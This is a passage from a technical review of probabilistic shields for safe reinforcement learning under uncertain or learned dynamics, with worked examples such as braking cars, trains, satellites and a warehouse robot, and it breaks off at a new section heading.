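Here P(s, a) is the set of possible distributions for action a, and μ is the one the adversary picks. The agent minimises the risk and the adversary maximises it. If applying B does not increase any entry of β, then β(s) is at least the true worst-case risk from s under the safest policy. A rough table that meets this condition makes the shield block more than necessary but doesn't make it unsafe. For specifications that need memory, the states are pairs, as in the product game.

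### Small risks that add up

A threshold on each action's worst-case risk would deal with the uncertainty about probabilities, but risks could still add up across actions, as they did over twenty openings of the tank's valve.

Heck and colleagues give an example with three steps. In each of the first two, the agent can act safely or take a 10 per cent risk of disaster. The third step carries an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. Suppose we allow disaster in at most 20 per cent of runs. A risky first step followed by the safest behaviour leads to disaster with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a shield with a threshold of 0.2 permits it. The calculation is the same at the second step, so the shield permits the risky action again. An agent that takes both risks meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

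The second risky action is acceptable only if the first step was safe. Heck and colleagues tried several ways for a shield to track this, all for MDPs with known probabilities. Their optimistic shield adds up the extra risk along the observed run and assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible after every random outcome that did not occur. It never blocks a safe policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those other outcomes. It keeps the total within the limit, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

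A third kind of shield uses recorded histories to learn which actions to permit, but learns nothing about the environment. It starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through the histories one by one. For each, it also permits the logged choice if even the riskiest policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The online version updates between episodes. Heck and colleagues prove that updating after every step can allow unsafe policies, even though each individual shield is safe.

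They compared these shields on agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. The per-state shield in the table compares each action with the safest action in the same state.

| Task and limit on disaster | No shield: disaster | Zero-risk shield: disaster / actions allowed | Per-state shield | Online shield with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 84% |
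| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% |
| Larger drone delivery, 20% | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% |

In the first two tasks, the per-state shield blocked nothing and the agents broke the limit. In the third, it kept them under the limit with fewer blocks than the online shield, but nothing guaranteed that outcome. The online shield kept to the limit each time, but it needs a lot of data. In most tasks, a version built from recorded histories came close to its final share of allowed actions after about 40,000 construction steps.

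### Carrying a budget along the run

The risk budget that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the agent divide among next states also works with uncertain probabilities. Each run starts with a violation budget p, the largest probability of violating the specification that the designer accepts. The shield accepts an action and a division of the budget under two conditions:

- The budget v(s′) for each next state s′ is at least β(s′), because less would not cover even the safest behaviour from there.
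- The expected next budget, under the worst distribution in P(s, a), is no greater than the current budget.

An unsafe state has β = 1 and so always takes a budget of 1.

In the three-step example with p = 0.2, a risky first step leads to disaster with probability 0.1. That leaves 0.1 for the 90 per cent of cases in which the run continues, so the budget in the second state is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The risky action there needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it. After a safe first step the budget is still 0.2, and the shield permits the risky action in the second state. The agent may also choose at random, and with a budget of 0.111 it can take the second risk about 12 per cent of the time, which brings the total probability of disaster to 20 per cent.

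Now suppose each risk is still 10 per cent, but the agent has only established an upper bound of 12 per cent. Even a single risky step might then carry a risk of 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.226. The shield no longer fully permits that step in either state, but still lets the agent take it some of the time. It permits the step fully once the upper bound falls to about 10.56 per cent. This takes many attempts because the step's risk is so close to the limit. At δ = 0.001 and an observed frequency of 10 per cent, it takes about 120,000 with Hoeffding's margin and a little over 30,000 with Clopper–Pearson.

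### From the learned set to the real environment

If the learned set contains the true probabilities, the soundness theorem guarantees that every policy that keeps to the shield's choices has at most probability p of a violation in the real environment.

The proof relies on the expected budget never rising from one step to the next, whichever distribution in the set is the true one. The expected budget therefore stays at most p. A run that has violated the specification has a budget of 1, and no budget is negative, so the probability of a violation can't exceed the expected budget and is also at most p. The agent never gets stuck, because a budget of at least β(s) always allows the safest action in s.

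The confidence level and the violation limit p are separate probabilities. If p is 0.1 and the learned set contains the true transition probabilities with 95 per cent confidence, at least 95 per cent of possible data sets yield a shield that keeps violations to at most 10 per cent of runs. The others may yield a shield that allows more, and the agent's designer cannot tell whether the logged data set is one of them.

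A shield could easily be sound by blocking nearly every action, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound how much reward is lost by using the shield. For this bound, they need the stronger assumption that the history of cells and actions reveals the exact concrete states. The assumption holds trivially if every concrete state is its own cell. The tank with ten-litre cells violates it, since several levels are consistent with the same history. Without the assumption, the best safe policy may act differently in two concrete states that the shield cannot distinguish, and the shield might then be unable to certify that policy, however much data it had.

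When later rewards count less by a factor γ per step, the guaranteed loss, as a share of the whole range of possible returns, is at most

γ^T + (Tη + d) / (κ + Tη + d),

plus a term for an inexact β. T can be any whole number, so one picks the best. η is the largest error in any learned distribution, and d is the largest gap between the learned and true values of the safest achievable risk. κ is the slack, the amount by which some policy stays under the limit even in the worst case.

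The formula shows that the loss vanishes as the model improves, but the bound is weak at realistic sample sizes. With γ = 0.95, κ = 0.05 and d = 0, an error η of 0.001 still allows a loss of 57 per cent of the range. The bound falls to 2.5 per cent at η = 0.00001, but guaranteeing margins that small with Hoeffding's inequality would take tens of billions of samples per action. The case for using such a shield in practice therefore has to come from experiments.

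### Robust shields against point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested four shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game. One shield used the true probabilities, and another treated observed frequencies as exact. The other two used Clopper–Pearson intervals at 95 per cent overall confidence, one with the transition graph given and the other learning it using an assumed minimum probability. The learned models used between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state.

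Once there was enough data to build them, both robust shields met the safety threshold in every case. Their agents received little reward at first, because the wide intervals made the shields block most rewarding behaviour. As samples accumulated, their reward approached that of agents using the fully informed shield. Agents using the point-estimate shield often received more reward than those using the robust shields, notably in Pacman, but frequently missed the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes.

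With too little data, sometimes no robust shield existed. In the slippery version of Pacman, the intervals were so wide that the worst-case risk from the starting state exceeded p even under the safest policy. The shield that had to learn the graph also needed enough samples to rule out unseen next states. A point-estimate shield can produce a table of permitted actions from almost any data, so it gives no sign that the data is insufficient.

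Point estimates do badly partly because a shield selects actions with low estimated risk, which favours those whose risk has been underestimated. Random error alone doesn't fully explain the problem, since an observed frequency is roughly as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 8 per cent, the shield allows an estimated risk of up to 5 per cent, and the log holds 50 attempts at each action. An action passes if it failed at most twice, which happens with probability 23 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is 92 per cent, and the agent can then take that action without limit. With 1,000 attempts at each, the chance that any of them passes is well under 1 per cent. Suilen and colleagues saw the same tendency outside shielding. Policies planned on point estimates often performed worse in the true MDP than the learned model predicted,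 while robust policies mostly did at least as well as predicted.

The experiments provide less evidence about how safe the robust shields are. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, and 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 18 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the theorem. The sampling also differs from that in a refinement loop. A simulator supplied the same number of samples for every action, including dangerous ones, before the shielded agent began to learn, whereas an agent's own log covers actions far less evenly.

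### Shields from a fixed data set

Sometimes nobody can collect more data, for example because experiments are too dangerous. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from existing records. They assume that the designer knows the transition graph, the unsafe states and the target states.

Their algorithm turns the records into an interval MDP and computes, for each action, the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. The shield permits an action if this probability exceeds 1 − θ, for a chosen tolerance θ. If no action in a state meets this threshold, the shield permits those with probabilities close to the highest. The shield then restricts a method for improving on the baseline, which is the policy that produced the records. Where an action has too few records,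 the method copies the baseline's behaviour, and the shield removes unsafe actions from that too.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, every permitted action leaves the agent a way to succeed with probability at least 1 − θ, provided that at least one action passes the shield's test in every state. To keep the computation manageable, they ignore risks already taken, so the guarantee applies to each decision separately. In Heck and colleagues' three-step example with θ = 0.2, Galesloot and colleagues' shield would therefore permit both risky steps.

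The implementation also departs from the theorem. Hoeffding's inequality puts a margin around the observed frequency, but Galesloot and colleagues, like Suilen and colleagues before them, put the same margin around the smoothed estimate. The stated confidence doesn't follow unless the margin also covers the difference between the two. When an accident is rare and there are few possible outcomes, smoothing raises the estimate and does no harm. But if the robot has 50 possible next states, w = 10, and 180 of 200 attempts ended in the lane, the smoothed estimate is 29 per cent and the upper bound, at δ = 0.001, is 43 per cent, even though the action failed in 90 per cent of the attempts.

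In the experiments, each of four tasks ran 1,000 times with fresh data sets of various sizes. Shielded agents generally did better than unshielded ones when data was scarce, and the gain was greatest in the worst 1 per cent of runs. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst shielded runs beat the average of all unshielded runs at every data size. On a frozen lake with holes, small data sets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

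Narrow intervals cannot explain the gains with the smallest data sets. One task used random MDPs with about 800 transitions, θ = 0.2 and an overall error allowance of 0.1. By the Hoeffding formula, an action that might lead straight into a trap needs more than 120 recorded attempts to pass, even if none of them ended in the trap. With less data, the shield relies largely on the known graph and on its rule for states where no action passes.

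Galesloot and colleagues judge safety by reward, arguing that a negative average return means the policy sometimes enters an unsafe state. But a policy that occasionally falls into a hole can still have a positive average, so the results show fewer clearly unsafe policies without giving the accident rate.

In some tasks, more data made the shielded baseline worse. The intervals narrowed while the tolerance θ stayed the same, so the shield allowed more actions, including some with a real risk that it had blocked when the intervals were wide. Galesloot and colleagues found it hard to choose one tolerance for all data sizes, so they chose values that worked well for small data sets, where the shield helped most.

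## Refining models of continuous systems

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a log almost never contains the same state twice. Counting transitions therefore makes sense only after grouping the states into cells. For physical systems, engineers often know the form of the equations of motion but not the values of some parameters. A shield can then start with several versions of the equations and discard those that an observation contradicts. If the equations are unknown, a program can learn to predict the next state, and the shield has to allow for the largest possible prediction error.

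### Discarding candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a finite set of candidate models. Each combines differential equations for the environment with a control program that chooses an action at regular intervals. Each also has a computer-checked proof that the control program keeps the system safe if the equations are right. The ModelPlex tool derives two tests from every candidate. The controller monitor checks whether the candidate's control program would allow a given action in the current state. The model monitor checks whether the candidate's equations could have produced an observed step.

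At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It removes every candidate whose model monitor rejects the last observed step.
2. It permits only the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining candidates accept.
3. The learner picks one of these actions and updates its policy as usual.

Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the agent reaches is safe if the initial set contains an accurate model. A model is accurate if its equations allow every step that the real environment makes, which is the over-approximation condition again. An accurate model passes every model monitor test, so it stays in the set. At each step, the shield therefore permits only actions that this model's controller monitor accepts, and the model's safety proof covers the next state. Inaccurate models in the set can only make the shield block more actions.

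The theorem also requires at least one action that is allowed under all remaining candidate models. This can fail, for instance, if an aircraft has to climb under one model and descend under another.

Discarding a candidate in this way is sound because a single observed step that its equations cannot produce refutes it. Deleting a transition just because nobody has seen it is not sound. The method's weakness is that the initial set of candidates may not contain an accurate model. Fulton and Platzer provide a library of edits that change a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance to the equations or making a static obstacle move in a circle. An engineer can use these edits to add candidates before training, but has to anticipate how the real system will differ from the model.

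### Three braking strengths

Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle. Every half second, the agent either holds its speed or brakes. The designer doesn't know how strongly the brakes slow the car and considers three values of the deceleration b: 4, 6 and 8 m/s². A car at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so holding the speed for another half second is safe if the distance to the obstacle is at least

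0.5v + v²/(2b).

| Braking strength (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Distance needed to hold speed once more | Speed after braking for half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 m | 60 m | 18 m/s |
| 6 | 33.3 m | 43.3 m | 17 m/s |
| 8 | 25 m | 35 m | 16 m/s |

With all three candidates in the set, the shield makes the agent brake once the obstacle is less than 60 metres away. Suppose the true strength is 6. If the agent brakes briefly while it is still far from the obstacle, its speed falls to 17 m/s, which contradicts the other two candidates. From then on, the shield lets it hold 20 m/s until it is 43.3 metres from the obstacle. Only removing the weakest candidate makes this possible, since ruling out a strength of 8 permits nothing new when the other candidates already required more caution.

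An agent that chooses actions only for reward might never test its brakes early. Fulton and Platzer therefore describe a variant that sometimes chooses an action because it can rule out a candidate model. They prove that the probability of a wrong candidate remaining tends to zero if every state has an action that is safe under all candidates and shows that candidate to be wrong. Braking meets both conditions whenever the car is moving.

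In their main experiment, one car followed another, and an unknown factor multiplied the relative acceleration. The factor changed between episodes but stayed fixed within each. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent never crashed, while an agent using an earlier method with a single model crashed 204 times and earned less reward. The simulations used simplified dynamics with discrete steps, and the researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the computer-checked proofs don't cover the code that ran.

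### When the true model is missing or discarded

Suppose the road is wet and the true braking strength is 3 m/s², which is not among the candidates. The shield lets the car hold its speed at 60 metres from the obstacle, so the car might not start braking until 50 metres. It would then hit the obstacle at 10 m/s, because it needs 66.7 metres to stop. Before the agent first brakes, no observation contradicts the candidates, so this danger cannot be detected from the log.

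Once the agent does brake, its speed falls to 18.5 m/s, and the algorithm discards all three candidates. The published pseudocode permits only the actions that every remaining candidate accepts. If no candidate remains, every action meets this condition, so the shield blocks nothing. The tank game's "paradise" state had the same effect. An implementation needs an explicit rule for an empty candidate set, such as braking to a standstill.

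A true strength of 5 would also contradict all three candidates, although the shield for a strength of 4 would have been safe. The designer can avoid this by giving the candidates ranges instead of single values. For example, a model that allows any strength from 4 to 6 is accurate for 5.

Measurement noise can make the algorithm discard the true model even when the designer included it. Suppose the true strength is 4 and the speedometer's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s. Requiring an exact match would discard every candidate at once, so the designer keeps a candidate if the reading is within 0.5 m/s of its prediction. At the first test, the reading has about a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 17.5 m/s, in which case the algorithm discards the true strength and keeps 6. The shield then lets the car hold its speed at 43.3 metres from the obstacle, and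 even with full braking from 33.3 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s.

Each later reading has a 4.6 per cent chance of being more than 0.5 m/s off in either direction, so after 15 tests the true model is about as likely to have been discarded as not. A tolerance of five standard deviations, or 1.25 m/s, would bring the chance of wrongly discarding it below one in a million per test. Separating neighbouring candidates reliably would then take more than half a second of braking. Two seconds is enough, because the predicted speeds are 12, 8 and 4 m/s by that point.

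### Narrowing parameters inside a single proof

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, replace the list of candidates with bounds on unknown quantities and allow for noisy measurements. In their first example, a train has to stop before a point e on the track. The agent commands an acceleration u between −B and A, but the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield knows only that θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max. Full braking therefore slows the train by at least

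b = θ_min · B − φ_max,

and the shield keeps the position x and speed v within the condition x + v²/(2b) ≤ e.

The safety proof treats the bounds as symbols, so it holds for all their values and nobody has to repeat it when new data tighten them. An engineer has to prove four things about the condition:

- It implies that the train is safe.
- Every permitted action preserves it until the next decision.
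- Whenever it holds, at least one permitted action exists.
- Tightening a bound never turns a state that satisfies it into one that doesn't.

The last requirement holds for the train because better bounds can only raise b. With B = 1 m/s², θ_min = 0.8 and φ_max = 0.2, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.6 m/s², and a train at 20 m/s needs 333 metres to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the rate rises to 0.9 m/s² and the distance falls to 222 metres.

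The unknown can also be a whole function. In a second example, the slope of the track adds an unknown acceleration f(x) that changes by at most k per metre. A noisy measurement ω_i at position x_i then limits f at the train's current position too, though less tightly the farther away it is. A weighted average of several measurements gives

f(x) ≤ Σ λ_i (ω_i + k|x − x_i|) + zσ √(Σ λ_i²)

with probability at least 1 − ε. The weights λ_i add up to 1, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and a standard normal variable exceeds z with probability ε.

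Averaging reduces the noise but uses measurements from farther away. With σ = 0.1 m/s² and ε = 10⁻⁶, z is 4.75, so a single measurement at the current position has a margin of 0.475 m/s². Averaging 25 measurements, taken one metre apart over the last 24 metres, cuts the noise term to 0.095 m/s² but adds 12k for distance. The total margin is 0.107 m/s² on a smooth track with k = 0.001, but 0.695 m/s² on an irregular track with k = 0.05, which is worse than the single measurement. Feng and colleagues let a learned policy choose how to combine measurements, and it performed about as well as the best fixed rule or better on both kinds of track.

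### Spending a safety budget

Every such estimate has a probability ε of being wrong. The shield starts with a safety budget and deducts ε from it each time it computes a new bound. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating the bounds and keeps using the ones it has. Feng and colleagues prove that the entire run, however long, is safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the initial budget.

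The proof requires that the policy for selecting measurements not use their values, though it may use where the agent took them. A policy that used the values could compute 20 bounds, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, and keep the most favourable. If the errors were independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 was wrong would be 18 per cent. The shield also never uses a measurement at more than one decision time. An earlier reading may have influenced where the train went next, so using it again could indirectly bias the selection towards favourable readings.

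The guarantee still requires the equations to have the right form and the noise to have the stated distribution. If the brakes weaken as they heat up, no constant θ describes the train, and the proof doesn't apply.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations, with three training runs per setting. Neither the adaptive shield nor a version with fixed bounds allowed any crashes.

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Final reward, no shield | Fixed bounds | Adaptive bounds |
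|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low noise | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on smoother tracks, high noise | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Adaptive bounds restored most of the reward lost with fixed bounds. In the bridge task, the agent has to learn to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it finds the bridge. With fixed bounds, the shield could not take the bridge into account even after the agent found it, so the agent could not learn to cross. The simulators followed the models' equations, so the absence of crashes is weak evidence about what happens when those equations are wrong.

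The run-time overhead was at most 15 per cent of training time, but the method needs an engineer who can write the model and its proofs. Of the 32 statements to prove across the case studies, 27 required little or no human help. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

In *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, Kwon and colleagues (2025) also adapt a shield to hidden physical parameters, such as a robot's mass or friction, but infer these parameters with a learned representation instead of a hand-written formula. Their shield predicts how close the agent will come to danger and adds a margin for error, which conformal prediction sets from past prediction errors. They prove a probabilistic safety guarantee and report far fewer violations in simulation, though not zero.

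### Bounding dynamics learned from data

Gaussian-process regression is a common choice when a system's equations are unknown. It predicts a function's value at a new point from measurements at other points, and gives a standard deviation that grows with distance from the data. A kernel, which is a function of two points, determines how much a measurement at one affects the prediction at the other.

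*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) uses this method to build a shield. Reed and Lahijanian consider systems whose next state is f(x, a) plus random noise, where x is the current state, a is one of finitely many actions and f is unknown. Their variant, deep kernel learning, passes the state through a neural network before applying the kernel, which makes the predictions more accurate.

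A shield needs a bound on the prediction error. If μ(x) is the prediction for one component of f and σ(x) its standard deviation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ(x) − f(x, a)| ≤ σ(x) √(R² − γ) + √(½ λ(x) ln(2/δ)).

The first term accounts for the lack of data near x, and the second accounts for measurement noise. R is an upper bound on the complexity of f as measured by the kernel, γ is a deduction for what the data already explain, and λ(x) grows with the size of the noise.

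The bound assumes that f belongs to the family of functions the kernel can represent, that the complexity of f is at most R, that the noise never exceeds a known limit and that the samples are independent. The assumption about R is the hardest to justify. A function with a narrow spike between two data points fits the data as well as one without it but has a higher complexity, so the data alone cannot show that R is large enough. Feng and colleagues make this criticism of Gaussian-process methods in general, calling their assumptions "nearly impossible to validate experimentally".

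The neural network adds another difficulty because the bound treats the kernel as given. In one experiment, Reed and Lahijanian trained the network on all the data and then used 100 data points to make predictions. If those points were among the training data, their noise influenced the kernel. Using separate data for the two steps would avoid this.

### From error bounds to a grid

To reason about many steps, Reed and Lahijanian divide the state space into cells and build an interval MDP. For each cell and action, they compute the region containing the predicted next states from every point in the cell, then enlarge it by the noise and the error bound. The probability of reaching a target cell is high if the enlarged region lies inside that cell and low if the two don't overlap. If the region straddles the target cell's edge, the interval has to include both low and high probabilities.

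Suppose a robot should stop between 1 and 2 metres along a corridor, and everything beyond 2 metres is unsafe. From one cell, the predicted positions after an action range from 1.50 to 1.65 metres. The error is at most 0.1 metres with a probability of 99 per cent, and the noise is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3. We split the noise into three equally likely parts:

| Noise (metres) | Possible positions, including the error | Beyond 2 metres? |
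|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to −0.1 | 1.10 to 1.65 | no |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 1.30 to 1.85 | no |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.50 to 2.05 | possibly |

The third part adds its full probability of one third to the upper bound on the risk. The other two each add 1 per cent of their probability, because the error bound may be wrong, which brings the total to 34 per cent. If more data reduce the error to 0.04 metres, the highest possible position falls to 1.99 metres and the upper bound drops to 1 per cent. A finer grid could also help by narrowing the range of predictions.

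This calculation treats the 1 per cent as if the learning error were random at every step. But for a given data set, the error bound is either right or wrong, and where it is wrong, a robot will have the same problem on every visit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this confusion by keeping the confidence in the model separate from the permitted risk.

The calculation also requires the noise distribution. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) notes a similar difficulty with some earlier methods, which need direct samples of the noise. These are hard to get when the system's dynamics are unknown, so the paper proposes building the intervals from observed data instead.

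### What the maximal set contains

Reed and Lahijanian compute the shield by elimination, starting with every action allowed in every cell. The algorithm calculates the probability of a violation for the riskiest policy that uses only allowed actions, under the worst probabilities in the intervals. When an action's risk reaches the limit p, the algorithm removes it and repeats the calculation. If this would leave a cell with no actions, the algorithm keeps the least risky one, and the calculated risk shows that the cell is not safe.

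The algorithm assumes the riskiest permitted behaviour in later steps, so it can stop small risks from adding up past the limit without a record of past risks. In Heck and colleagues' three-step example, it keeps the risky action at the second step but removes the one at the first, because taking both would exceed the limit of 0.2.

Reed and Lahijanian prove that every policy that follows the shield from a cell with a calculated risk below p violates the specification with a probability below p. The same bound holds for the real system if the intervals contain the true probabilities. They also state that the algorithm returns the maximal set of safe policies.

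That set doesn't contain every safe policy. In the three-step example, an agent that takes the first risk and then plays safe would stay within the limit, but the shield blocks it. The algorithm can even remove an action it could safely have kept. Suppose an agent can take an action with a 10 per cent risk at the first step, then choose between a safe route and a risky one. The risky route carries a 15 per cent risk at once and more later, for a total of 30 per cent. Early in the calculation, the algorithm has counted only the 15 per cent, so it calculates the first action's risk as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235, which is above the limit of 0.2, and removes the action. It later removes the risky route as well, which would reduce the first action's risk to 10 per cent, but it never restores that action. The shield is then more conservative than necessary, though no less safe.

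### From a small test system to a satellite

In the first experiments, a system with two state variables had to stay within a square, avoid obstacles and, in one version, dry off before visiting a charging station. The learned models used 1,000 data points for each action, and the limit p was 5 per cent. Reed and Lahijanian simulated 1,000 steps from each of a million random starting points and found no violations. Building the grid model took about 16 minutes, and computing the shield took less than a second.

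The larger experiment used a simulated Earth-observation satellite, which could recharge, send data, slow its reaction wheels or photograph one of 32 targets. The model tracked six variables, including battery power and wheel speed. Its grid had 51,450 states and took 17 hours to build. The shield required only that the satellite remain safe for the next two one-minute steps. It could guarantee this in 59.6 per cent of the states, and it found no action that would guarantee it in 20.4 per cent.

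Reed and Lahijanian then simulated 1,000 satellites that chose actions at random for ten orbits. All survived with the shield, but without it all failed well before the end, usually because they ran out of power. The proof, however, covers only two minutes at a time. When the specification required safety forever, the algorithm found no safe action in any state. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that the six variables leave out too much, such as the direction the wheels spin. Adding variables would make the model more accurate, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

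### Checking for a way back

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) avoid the grid by checking one action at a time. They assume the designer already has a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a safe region that the system never leaves while the backup controller is running.

When the agent proposes an action, the shield uses a learned Gaussian-process model to predict the states that would follow if the agent took it and the backup controller then ran for N steps. An ellipsoid represents the uncertainty about the state at each step. The shield permits the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. If the shield permitted the previous action, the backup controller should still be able to return the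 system to the invariant set. The agent can therefore leave this set, which may be small, as long as it can return in time.

If each check fails with probability at most ε_t, the probability of any failure in a run is at most the sum of the ε_t. For example, if ε_t is one in 10,000 at every step, a 200-step run is safe with probability at least 98 per cent. This bound requires the learned model's error margins to be correct and the predicted states to be close to normally distributed.

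The published method for sizing the ellipsoids doesn't quite guarantee the stated ε_t. It uses 3.82 standard deviations, which is right for a single variable. With four variables, an ellipsoid of that size contains only about 99.4 per cent of a normal distribution, and with 11 variables about 80 per cent. The risk is smaller than these figures suggest, because crossing a flat boundary depends on the error in only one direction. But the risk accumulates when a safe region has several boundaries and is checked at many predicted steps, and the proof doesn't account for this.

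Goodall and Belardinelli also tested whether the predictions were normally distributed. The predictions failed the test at 13 of 21 steps in the first obstacle-avoidance task and at 13 of 20 in the harder versions. The deviations were small, but each test used 5,000 samples, which is too few to learn much about events with a probability of one in 10,000.

In ten control tasks with five runs each, the shielded agents had no violations at the end of training. By the researchers' count, they earned the highest reward among the methods that were always safe in seven of the tasks, even though two competing methods had access to the exact dynamics. On a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, they earned 91.3, compared with 85.1 and 81.2. However, violations did occur early in training, before the learned model was accurate enough, so the guarantee doesn't cover that period.

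The method also depends on the backup controller. In the hardest task, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables had to hop forward. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright and safe but the learned policy never acted. The invariant set was tiny compared with the range of movements that hopping requires. Goodall and Belardinelli also did not prove that the set was safe, but tested each candidate set with 256 simulated runs. Even if no run fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, far above the one in 10,000 that the shield was supposed to allow per step.

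The computation becomes demanding above about 20 state variables, and Goodall and Belardinelli suggest deep kernel learning as a remedy. In *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)*, Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026) instead learn a simpler, linear model of the dynamics. They combine it with a control barrier function, a measure of distance from danger that the shield tries to keep above zero over several steps. They report significantly fewer violations than competing methods in high-dimensional environments, with no loss of task performance.

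## Collecting data while the shield restricts the agent

A car can safely learn how strong its brakes are by testing them far from any obstacle. Other gaps in a model are harder to close because the missing data can only come from an action that the shield blocks. The agent collects no samples of that action, so the uncertainty about it never shrinks, and that uncertainty may be the only reason the shield blocks it.

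### A harmless aisle that stays closed

Suppose the warehouse robot delivers parcels to a loading bay by one of two routes. The long route takes 30 steps and is safe. The short route takes 10 steps and crosses a wet patch, where the robot may slide into the forklift lane. The designer knows the transition graph, so the model includes the slide, but nobody has measured its probability, which is in fact 1 per cent. The shield permits a route if its worst-case risk, given the data, is at most 5 per cent.

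Before the first trip, the data fit any slide probability from 0 to 1. In the worst case a slide is certain, so the shield blocks the short route and the robot takes the long one. After 10,000 trips, the log still contains no crossing of the wet patch, so the interval still runs from 0 to 1. The new shield is therefore the same as the first, and the short route stays blocked permanently.

A little data would be enough to open the route. After 59 crossings without a slide, the zero-count bound puts the upper limit on the risk below 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If one slide occurs, getting below 5 per cent takes 93 crossings. At a true risk of 1 per cent, 59 crossings cause 0.6 slides on average, and the open route would then save 200,000 steps over the next 10,000 trips.

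This is harder when more steps are uncertain. If the robot could slide at any of the ten steps, the limit on the chance of a slide at each step would have to be about 0.5 per cent to keep the total under 5 per cent, and establishing that limit would take about 600 trips without a slide. The shield blocks the turn into the aisle because of what might happen at step ten, which prevents the robot from collecting data about any of the ten steps.

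A better estimator would not help, because a much more slippery warehouse would produce the same log. If the shield must be safe in both warehouses, it cannot freely allow the first crossing in either one.

### What to assume about an untried action

A model learned from the agent's log has no transition for an action the agent has never taken in a given state, but the solver needs one. Waga and colleagues' dynamic shield adds a transition to an extra state that is always safe and has no exit. Without this state, the standard construction would block the action because the model has no transition that keeps the agent safe. Waga and colleagues object that no evidence supports such a block. Their shield still blocks an action if even one of the environment's reactions to it in the learned model leads to a violation.

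The extra state also affects whether the states before it count as safe. A state with an untried action counts as safe even if every action the agent has tried there leads to an accident. The shield may therefore let the agent enter a state where no action avoids an accident.

Tappler and colleagues use two different assumptions. During training, their model treats an untried action as leaving the agent where it is. This seems more neutral than calling the action safe, but it has the same effect on the calculated risk. If x_h(s) is again the lowest risk from state s within h steps, a transition from s back to itself means that

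x_h(s) ≤ x_{h−1}(s) ≤ … ≤ x_0(s) = 0

for every state that is not itself unsafe. The untried action therefore always passes, and any state that has one counts as free of risk. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues send untried actions to an unsafe state instead, which blocks them. By then the agent has finished exploring, so the change costs no training data, but an agent that missed a good route during training cannot discover it later.

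A shield built on worst-case intervals is cautious from the start. It needs the transition graph, because otherwise the worst case for any untried action would be an immediate accident. With the graph, it can at least permit untried actions that have no dangerous outcome.

The three approaches have different drawbacks in the wet aisle. The table compares a harmless aisle with one where the robot slides on 30 per cent of crossings, assuming the robot takes the short route whenever it is allowed to.

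| Treatment of the crossing | Slides if the risk is 30% | Outcome if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe until it fails once (Waga and colleagues) | 1 | Open for about 100 trips, then closed for good |
| No change, then the observed frequency (Tappler and colleagues, training) | About 1, or 300 if the shield updates every 1,000 trips | Usually stays open |
| Worst case in the interval | 0 | Never opens |

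Further crossings correct an estimate that is too low, but an estimate that is too high can close the aisle and prevent the crossings that would correct it. The word "usually" in the second row hides this difference. Suppose the shield updates after every trip. If the robot slides for the first time within its first 19 crossings, the observed frequency is above 5 per cent and the shield closes the aisle. At a true risk of 1 per cent, this happens with a probability of about 17 per cent. Updating every 1,000 trips nearly eliminates these false alarms, but if the aisle is dangerous, the robot may slide some 300 times before the first update.

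### Learning probabilities behind the shield

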